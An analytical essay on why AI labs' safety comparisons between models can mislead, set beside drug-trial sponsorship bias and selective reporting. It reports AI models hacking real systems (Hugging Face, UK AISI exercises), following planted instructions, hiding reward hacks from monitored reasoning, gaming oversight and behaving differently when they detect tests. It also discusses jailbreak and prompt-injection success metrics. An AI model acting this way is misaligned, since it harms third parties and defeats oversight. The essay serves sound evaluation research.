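OpenAI's use of safeguards varies between tests in the same card. It tested responses to users under 18 with that age group's protections on, and ran the Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards. For Gray Swan's prompt injection test, OpenAI describes Astra as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" but doesn't state whether Sol also had safeguards. If Sol had none, some of Astra's advantage may come from protections that OpenAI could also have added to Sol.

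OpenAI was clearer about the ExploitGym test with the planted second target, in which it ran Sol without production safeguards. It devised the test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on ExploitGym problems. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the release, that it believes the safeguards in use at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the two products might differ far less than the two models.

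Comparisons between companies raise the same problem, often because outsiders test through a developer interface while customers use a website or an app. Before the US midterms, a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of their answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If that is right, the interface does not explain Claude's high error rate.

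Companies have raised this objection before, with more success. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta complained that the journalists had tested Llama 2, "a model for developers", when the public would use its Meta AI product. Proof News then tried a handful of the questions on the consumer products. According to its article *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Meta AI and Google's Gemini gave stock answers that were not very informative but contained no errors. This supports Meta's objection only weakly, because Proof News had already shared those questions with the companies, and they could have fixed the answers.

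Outside researchers cannot always choose which configuration to test. When the research group AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots before German state elections, it used the developer interfaces for Google's and OpenAI's models because technical restrictions prevented it from collecting the chatbots' answers automatically. It warned that its data might be a poor guide to what ordinary users saw. A developer can test its own models through both the chatbot and the developer interface, so it has less excuse for reporting only one set of results.

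### Weak comparators in drug trials

Drug companies make similar choices when they test their products against a rival's. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. They found 42 reports, 33 of them with company sponsorship. For 30 of the sponsored trials, they replaced the drugs' names in the abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", removed the doses, and asked two physicians which drug had done better. The physicians, who did not know who had paid for the trial, agreed every time, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 trials.

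California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments* reports that Eli Lilly's olanzapine beat Janssen's risperidone in all five trials that Lilly funded, while risperidone won three of the four that Janssen funded.

Heres and colleagues looked for trial features that might have helped the sponsor, and several involved the rival drug's dose. Some of Janssen's competitors allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had found that 4–8 mg was the best range and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which excluded the most effective dose, 20 mg. A developer could similarly handicap an older model by running it at a poor setting.

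The choice of patients could also favour the newer drug. Doctors had been prescribing risperidone for more than five years when companies started comparing newer drugs with it, so some patients in those trials may already have tried it without success. Including such patients would give the newer drug an advantage, and few reports stated that they had been left out.

Heres and colleagues stressed that they had no proof that any of these features changed a result, and that most were subtle. Later evidence suggests a different main cause. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, studied a much larger set of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, in which different sponsors often tested the same combination of drugs. A drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12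 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

Oostrom found that companies do choose weaker drugs for comparison. But among trials of the same drugs, neither the dose nor any other recorded feature of the trial explained the sponsor's advantage, and most of that advantage came from unpublished trials. This is evidence against the theory that companies win mainly by testing rival drugs at the wrong dose. It is weaker evidence about the choice of patients, because Oostrom's data covered their age, sex and severity of illness but apparently not whether the comparison drug had failed them before.

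The contradictions largely disappear when researchers pool the trials. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found a consistent ranking, with olanzapine more effective than risperidone and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. For new trials, Heres and colleagues also suggested asking the rival manufacturer what dose its drug should have. An AI company comparing its model with a competitor's could likewise ask the competitor to choose the settings.

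### Prompts that the old model failed

Many safety tests use prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly, which can favour the new model in a comparison. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". The GPT-5.1 addendum explains that some of the conversations are seeded with bad responses from past models, so the new model has to recover from an older one's mistakes.

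The fixed set of jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's card for Astra has a similar origin. OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, and noted in the card that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol were "expected" for this reason. In the post two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests and Sol 59%, which is a 79% reduction in failures. The post did not mention where the prompts came from, so readers had no reason to suspect that the test might favour the newer model.

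Selecting prompts in this way can produce an improvement out of nothing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts. The old model fails on half of them 10% of the time and on the other half 50% of the time, so its overall failure rate is 30%. The developer runs every prompt once and keeps those that the old model failed, which will be about 300. It then runs the old model again on those 300, along with a new model that is exactly as safe overall but has unrelated weak points:

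| Prompts, by difficulty for the old model | Number | Kept after one failure | Old model fails again | New model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10% failure rate) | 500 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Hard (50% failure rate) | 500 | 250 | 125 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 130 (43%) | 90 (30%) |

The new model appears to have 31% fewer failures (40/130), although neither model is safer than the other.

Part of this effect is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to look less extreme when measured again. The old model failed on all 300 prompts in the first run but only 130 in the second, because many of its first failures were due to chance. A developer who compared the new model with the first run would report a 70% reduction. Running the old model again prevents that error, but the 31% reduction remains because five sixths of the selected prompts are hard for the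 old model, compared with half of the original collection, while for the new model they are an ordinary mixture.

The size of the effect depends on how much the two models' weak points overlap. Successive models from one company share much of their training, so a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the next. If three quarters of the prompts were equally hard for both models, the new model would fail on 110 of the 300 and the false reduction would be 15%. If the weak points were identical, there would be no false reduction.

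The effect grows when failures are concentrated in a few prompts, as they tend to be with jailbreaks. For example, an attacker might try 10,000 prompts on the old model, of which 9,500 work 1% of the time and 500 work 80% of the time. About 495 would succeed. When the tester repeats those 495, the old model fails on 65% of them. A new model with the same overall failure rate but unrelated weak points fails on 5%, an apparent reduction of 92%. A reduction as large as Astra's 79% on prompts written to defeat older models is therefore possible without any gain in safety. Real models will share more weak points than the two in this example, so it does not show that Astra's reduction is false.

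It also matters which older model supplied the failures. If that model preceded both Sol and Astra and resembled both equally, the selection would favour neither. OpenAI doesn't say in its cards when it collected the Production Benchmark cases or which models had failed them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained in 2025 that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about the tests beyond the names of the categories. There is some evidence that the bias is modest. GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant both did worse than their immediate predecessors in several categories, which would be unlikely if the selection strongly favoured newer models.

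A tester can produce the same effect by adjusting a whole scenario. OpenAI "repeatedly revised" its message board test, in which the models found instructions to misbehave, until the test produced the behaviour the company wanted to study. If OpenAI used Sol to decide which revisions to keep, the test was partly fitted to Sol's weaknesses. The card doesn't identify the model used for the revisions.

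### Why developers use hard cases

Developers have good reason to look for prompts that their models fail. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks in 2025 because its models had nearly perfect scores on the older, easier tests, which could no longer distinguish one model from another. A halving of the failure rate is easier to detect when failures are common. Without pairing, a tester needs about 80 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, but about 4,700 for a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Past failures are also the faults that a developer most needs to fix, so it makes sense to check whether the next model still has them.

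OpenAI does warn repeatedly in its cards that the error rates on these tests are "not representative of average production traffic". Readers can learn from this that both models fail more often on the tests than in real use, but they could still assume that the difference between the models is fair. The note on the jailbreak prompts is more useful because it explains that the prompts were aimed at the older models.

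Measurements from real use can disagree with the hard tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the Production Benchmarks for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT), but OpenAI found an improvement, with high statistical confidence, in a live comparison with users. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model with users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Bad responses are so rare in live use that a small trial gives very wide error bars, but live measurements draw on conversations that nobody selected for an old model's failures.

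### Fairer ways to choose the prompts

The simplest remedy is to identify the kinds of request that caused past failures, then write or collect new prompts of those kinds for the comparison. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a random 300 would give both models a failure rate of about 30%. New prompts take more work, and a developer may need many of them if failures are rare. They can also make results harder to compare across documents. OpenAI first reported that Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to admit that its search tool was unavailable. In an appendix added later that month, after OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests, the rates were 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of almost fifty. The update may account for the change, but readers can't check whether it does.

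A developer that wants to keep only hard prompts can use both models to select them. If it runs the 1,000 prompts once on each model and keeps every prompt that either one failed, about 510 remain. When it runs both models again on those prompts, each fails on about 35%, and the false improvement is gone. This works only if the new model is not trained on the selected prompts afterwards. The set also goes out of date with the next release, because a third model was not used in the selection and would show the same false improvement over the first two.

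If the same automated attacker generates both the training examples and the test prompts, a model may learn to recognise that attacker's style without becoming more resistant in general. For half of Astra's fixed jailbreak prompts, OpenAI used an attacker that had produced none of the training data. A high refusal rate on that half would be good evidence that the training generalises to other attackers. But the held-out attacker also wrote its prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison may still overstate Astra's improvement over Sol.

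OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers are better in this respect. These attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, so they can look for Astra's weak points as well as Sol's. OpenAI kept them out of training too, and Astra still did better than earlier models. That result is stronger evidence of a real gain than the 91.5%. However, the attackers came from OpenAI's internal red-teaming, and if that work was mostly on older models, they may be better at finding those models' faults than Astra's.

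OpenAI wrote two of its other tests, the one with the automated reviewer and the one with warnings and access barriers, after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have practised on either. But the timing does not make the choice of scenarios neutral, because the people who wrote the tests already knew how earlier models misbehaved. For example, OpenAI designed the ExploitGym test with the planted target in response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

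An outside group may find faults that the developer's tests miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a new test for Astra from recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In OpenAI's own test of whether Astra would attack forbidden targets, it never did. Astra often suspected that the institute's environment was simulated, which may have made it less careful. The card gives no figure for Astra's predecessor, Sol, on the institute's test, so readers cannot tell which model was better.

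## What is counted as harm and who does the counting

Two testers can run the same prompts on the same two models and report different safety improvements, because each has to decide which responses are harmful, whether to count responses, conversations or series of attacks, and who will judge them. In OpenAI's message board test, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions to misbehave in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, a reduction of 100%. OpenAI also recorded how often the models engaged with the board at all, which their users had not asked them to do. Sol did so in 84% of runs and Astra in 27%, a reduction of 68%. Disclosing private information is clearly worse than replying to a stranger's message, so the first figure matters more, but a company that wants its agents to leave such boards alone would still want the second.

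A test can also count harmless answers as failures. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote from AI companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. A new model that refused all ten prompts would look much safer on this test, though most of the change could be over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

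### Attempts, scenarios and conversations

The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets that give way within a set number of attempts. Gray Swan's prompt injection test, with its rates of 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra within 15 attempts, uses the second meaning. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Solving for p with k = 15 gives about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. The same formula gives the rates for other numbers of attempts:

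| Attempts per scenario | Sol | Astra | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 72% |
| 15 | 27.0% | 8.5% | 69% |
| 100 | 88% | 45% | 49% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

Astra is a large improvement against an attacker who can try only a few times, but the two models would be almost equally vulnerable to one who can easily try 500 times.

The assumption behind the table is probably wrong, since some scenarios must be easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, Astra's attackers would succeed at the first attempt in 8.5% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest. Astra's rate would then be 8.5% whether attackers made one attempt or 500. Readers can't convert a 15-attempt rate into a rate for another number of attempts without knowing how the successes were spread across scenarios. OpenAI's chart helps because it also shows the rates for one and ten attempts.

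OpenAI's prompt injection test counts individual attacks, and 0.21% of them succeeded against Astra. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% is 40 times as high, but much of the gap arises because the two tests count different units. Under the same simple assumption, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded about three times as often per attempt as OpenAI's.

The unit matters in ordinary conversations too. OpenAI scores its simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm by the share of the model's messages that break no safety policy. A model that breaks policy in 1% of its messages would score 99%. If the breaches were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a single bad reply may harm someone in crisis. OpenAI uses a much stricter unit for its adaptive jailbreak attacks, where the model passes only if it resists every attack in the attacker's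 budget.

Comparing attack success rates can be meaningless if the attacks were allowed different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time and an older attack 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 tries at each prompt and the older one had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

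They also tested how much an attacker can gain from repetition alone. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, without any jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the plain prompts with one response each, and 88% for the most successful jailbreak with about 50 tries. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeating the plain prompts seems to have achieved most of the best jailbreak's success rate.

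Chouldechova and colleagues consider two success rates comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and both measurements are accurate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adopts the same distinction, treating how a tester counts attempts separately from how accurate the grader is.

### How grader error changes an improvement

A grader can miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If r is the true rate of harmful responses, then on average:

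observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

The first term is the real failures that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, and a tester gives it 10,000 responses from each model:

| Model | True failures | Caught | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 180 | 98 | 2.78% |
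| New model, half as many failures | 100 | 90 | 99 | 1.89% |
| New model, no safer, with sensitivity down to 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 98 | 1.98% |

When the true rate falls by half, from 2% to 1%, the observed rate falls by only 32%. Harmless responses are so common that a false alarm rate of 1% produces about as many flags as the new model's real failures do, and reducing real failures doesn't remove those false alarms. The absolute reduction is distorted much less. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here is 0.89, so a fall of one percentage point appears as 0.89 points.

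A reader who knows the grader's accuracy can undo the distortion:

r = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old model, the corrected rate is (0.0278 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 2%. But the correction requires knowing the grader's accuracy on each model. If the grader catches only half of the new model's failures, the observed rate falls by 29% although the new model is no safer than the old one, and readers could not tell this from a real improvement using the published rates alone. The grader could miss more failures if the new model's harmful answers were subtler, for example if they buried the dangerous detail in a polite warning.

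A grader that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look safer when both fail equally often. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's responses correctly. It reports a failure rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second because it raises more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second.

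In real tests, a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader frequently misclassified a characteristic safe response of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Other researchers have found that language models used as graders favour their own writing. Yet jailbreak studies rarely report the grader's accuracy separately for each model tested.

### Evidence on model graders

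Developers use language models as graders because no team of people could read hundreds of thousands of responses before a release. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, compared each attack's success rate under its inventors' own grader with its rate when three different graders all had to agree that it succeeded. Requiring agreement will lower almost any success rate, but it lowered some far more than others, with the largest drops for attacks whose original graders were lenient. Part of the apparent difference between attacks therefore came from how they were graded.

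When graders disagree in this way, at least one of them is wrong, but a tester can't tell which without a reference standard. That standard is usually the judgment of human experts, who also disagree, as the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025 did. Chouldechova and colleagues add that published accuracy figures for graders are hard to interpret because the studies behind them seldom define precisely what counts as harmful.

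False alarms are most troublesome when the harm is very rare. OpenAI's monitor for coding tasks has a top severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Every flag at that level so far has been a false alarm, apart from synthetic tests of the monitor. If flags at such a level fell by half from one model to the next, the most likely explanation would be that the monitor had made fewer mistakes.

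Some graders also reward features that have little to do with safety. HealthBench, a test of the quality and safety of health advice, awards points for meeting listed criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. The adjustment reverses the order of two models:

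| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 characters | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 characters | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The newer model scores slightly worse than the older one on health advice without the penalty and slightly better with it. OpenAI publishes both scores and explains the formula, so readers can decide whether the penalty is reasonable.

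### Blinded and unblinded assessors

Medical researchers have measured how knowing which treatment a patient received affects the person judging the outcome. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected trials in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Both judged the same patients, so differences in their results came from the assessors. The main analysis covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes were subjective, such as how well a patient could function.

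On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%. The interval was wide (4% to 57%), and results varied greatly between trials. Blinded and unblinded assessors mostly agreed, and the bias came from disagreements about a small number of patients. High agreement with human experts is therefore weak evidence that a model grader is unbiased. A grader that matches the experts on 95% of responses can still distort a comparison between models if most of its errors favour one of them.

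A grader from the same family as the new model may score that model's answers higher even when the models' names are hidden, because style is harder to hide. A developer can check for this by having people who don't know which model wrote each response regrade a random sample from each model, including responses that the grader passed. Regrading only the flagged responses would reveal false alarms but none of the failures the grader missed.

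### When the measure improves and the harm does not

Even a perfect grader can count the wrong thing. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested heart drugs, made doctors wary of surrogate outcomes. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting fewer deaths.

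The CAST researchers first gave patients a drug openly, and admitted to the main comparison only those whose extra heartbeats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide, or a matching placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had succeeded on the surrogate measure, suppression of extra heartbeats, in every patient in the comparison.

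Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model's training. To estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run and looked for shortcuts. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of earning a high score in training without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage containing the results.

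During the run, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who used those terms to measure misbehaviour would have reported a large improvement.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what different graders would have reported. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a given number of tasks at the start, and the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, it would have mentioned 888 of those 1,000 shortcuts, and about 800 of 1,260 in the same number of tasks by the end. A grader that counted openly discussed shortcuts would have found a fall of about 10%, while one that counted words would have found a fall of 61%. Only a grader that examined the solutions would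 have found the increase in shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon omits shortcuts from its reasoning. Any count of flags based on a model's written reasoning can likewise fall because the reasoning discloses less, even if the model's behavior hasn't changed.

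### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. In December 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*. This evaluation awareness can make one model appear safer than another when both behave identically in real use.

Suppose an old model and a new one both fail 10% of the time when they think a task is real and 2% of the time when they suspect a test. If the old model suspects a test in 10% of cases, its measured failure rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. If the new model suspects a test in half of cases, its measured rate is 6%. The developer would report 35% fewer failures even though customers would see no change.

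In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done for OpenAI's staff. When OpenAI excluded the tasks with these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness that the models put into words does not explain Astra's advantage. The reanalysis can't rule out an effect from awareness that Astra never wrote down.

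OpenAI relied more on a different check, which measured how realistic the simulation was. It showed Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The simulation was fairly convincing to Sol, but Astra may be better at noticing the remaining differences.

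In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, evaluation awareness was far more common. Astra voiced it in 41.1% of runs at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest. This is partly why Apollo treated Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as weak evidence in either direction. Even thousands of runs don't remove the doubt, because if the model recognises the test, more runs only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

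A model can mention being tested without this changing what it does, so OpenAI also counts "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its reasoning about being graded or monitored in a way that undermines the test. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the reasoning and judges whether the good behaviour seems to follow from that awareness. Astra's rates were higher than Sol's in some tests and lower in others. OpenAI acknowledges that these judgements can't establish causes. They also depend on a model grader, which has its own problems.

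Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as it may have done in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly recognised the simulation, the exercises would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But models can be wrong about what is simulated. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies described parts of their surroundings as simulated, then took unauthorised actions against real systems.

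## Results that are left out, changed or traded off

A developer may run hundreds of tests before a release and publish the results of only some. Readers who check a published result still can't see the results it was picked from. Selective reporting means deciding what to publish, or how prominently, based on how the results turned out. Chan (2008), in *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, identified two decisions that led to selective reporting in medicine: whether to publish a trial at all, and which of its analyses and results to include. A developer likewise decides whether to mention a test, and which of its categories, settings and scores to show.

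### How picking the best results creates an improvement

Suppose that Larch 1 and Larch 2, the invented models, are equally safe. Each fails 10% of the time on every one of 20 tests, and each test has 200 prompts. The true difference is zero, but the measured difference on each test has a standard error of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 3 percentage points. Larch 2 will therefore look a few points better on some tests and a few points worse on others. If the company sorts the tests by result, it will on average find this:

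| Tests | Larch 1 fails | Larch 2 fails | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best five for Larch 2 | 11.8% | 8.2% | 31% fewer failures |
| Middle ten | 10% | 10% | None |
| Worst five for Larch 2 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 44% more failures |
| All twenty | 10% | 10% | None |

If the company publishes only the best five tests, readers see 118 failures in 1,000 prompts for the old model and 82 in 1,000 for the new one. The usual formula gives a reduction of 3.6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 6.2, which seems to rule out chance. But the formula is valid only if the company chose the tests without looking at the results. If the company had named the same five tests in advance, the expected difference would have been zero.

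Larger tests reduce this error. With 2,000 prompts per test, the false reduction shrinks to about 1.2 points. But a new model usually has real improvements in some areas and real declines in others, and publishing only the improvements misleads readers however precise the measurements are.

### Trials with a complete list

Medical researchers can measure selective reporting because they can sometimes obtain a trial's protocol, the plan that lists its outcomes and that an ethics committee has to approve. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials, approved by committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in 1994 and 1995, with the 122 articles that followed. In 62% of the trials, the trial's researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

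The articles gave too little data for a pooled analysis on 50% of benefit outcomes and 65% of harm outcomes per trial. The odds of full reporting were higher for statistically significant results than for non-significant ones, by a factor of 2.4 for benefits (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0) and 4.7 for harms (1.8 to 12.0). With a factor of 4.7, if researchers fully reported half of the non-significant harm results, they would have fully reported 82% of the significant ones. They seem to have preferred significant results, which is not quite evidence that they hid bad news, since a significant harm result often counts against the drug.

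Chan and colleagues also surveyed the researchers, and 42 of the 49 who answered denied having any unreported outcomes, despite clear evidence to the contrary. For the same reason, a developer's assurance that it has left out nothing important is weak evidence, even if the person giving it is sincere.

To get a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency, including the failures. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical literature. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in articles that conveyed a positive result,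 and three were reported as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Model releases don't have this ambiguity, because the developer is both the sponsor and the publisher.

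Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). The figure for negative trials of the older drugs was 11%, by the update's slightly different count. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved, and it disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. There was no sign of selective reporting for the two newest drugs. Registration rules and a 2007 law on posting results probably helped. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may have helped too, and the study can't separate these causes.

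Of the eight negative trials that the journals misreported or never published, two tested desvenlafaxine. Neither found a significant benefit in its planned analysis. The published article pooled them and used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result significant. The abstract gave the combined result, while the separate, nonsignificant results first appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Although the article left nothing out, most readers would still have come away with the wrong impression.

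No outsider holds a list like the FDA's for language models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on benchmarks of all kinds. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. If that party is the developer, readers have no second source that could expose an omission.

### The journals' replies to COMPare

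Registration is supposed to let anyone compare a clinical trial's plan with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this works, ten years after leading journals began to require registration. The team checked all 67 trials that five of those journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They counted any declared change of outcome as correct reporting, without judging the reason for it.

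Trial authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without disclosing the additions, more than five per trial. Such undeclared changes are called outcome switching. The researchers checking the trials found discrepancies in 58 of them and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received.

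Both journals said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but the articles they published included several unplanned outcomes per trial. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registration. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected more reasonably that researchers sometimes realise during a trial that they chose a poor outcome. Pre-specification, they wrote, "is not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but it doesn't rebut the complaint, since Goldacre and colleagues accepted every change that trial authors had declared. They had also added two measures to their own study after it began, and said so in the paper.

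COMPare did not measure how often switching outcomes made a treatment look better. According to an earlier review that COMPare cites, switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials that researchers had checked for this. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes 152 registered surgical trials, of which 75 had discrepancies, and the discrepancies favoured a significant result in 21 of those. Much outcome switching may therefore be careless rather than self-serving, but readers of a single article can't tell which.

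### Results before and after registration

If researchers had been picking their best outcomes, positive results should have become rarer once they had to name the main outcome publicly. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by one American institute. They found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been in the public registry before publication.

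Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart disease other than their main one. If researchers had been free to make that the main measure instead, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall. The later trials did not face tougher comparators, since 60% of the early ones and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Drug companies were involved in 23 of the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. Better routine care is a more serious explanation, because a new drug can add less when patients are already doing well, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that it may have contributed. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials. A shift towards counting deaths or events such as strokes does not seem to explain the fall. By the descriptions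 in their tables, about half of the early trials that counted these outcomes found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later trials that did so.

The timing of registration is a problem for the theory, however. The American registry opened in 2000, after 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding, so those 18 can't have been registered before they started. Registration before publication could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end. But the study covers only 55 trials, and much else changed around 2000, so it is suggestive evidence at best. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim.

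### Dropped tests and changed categories

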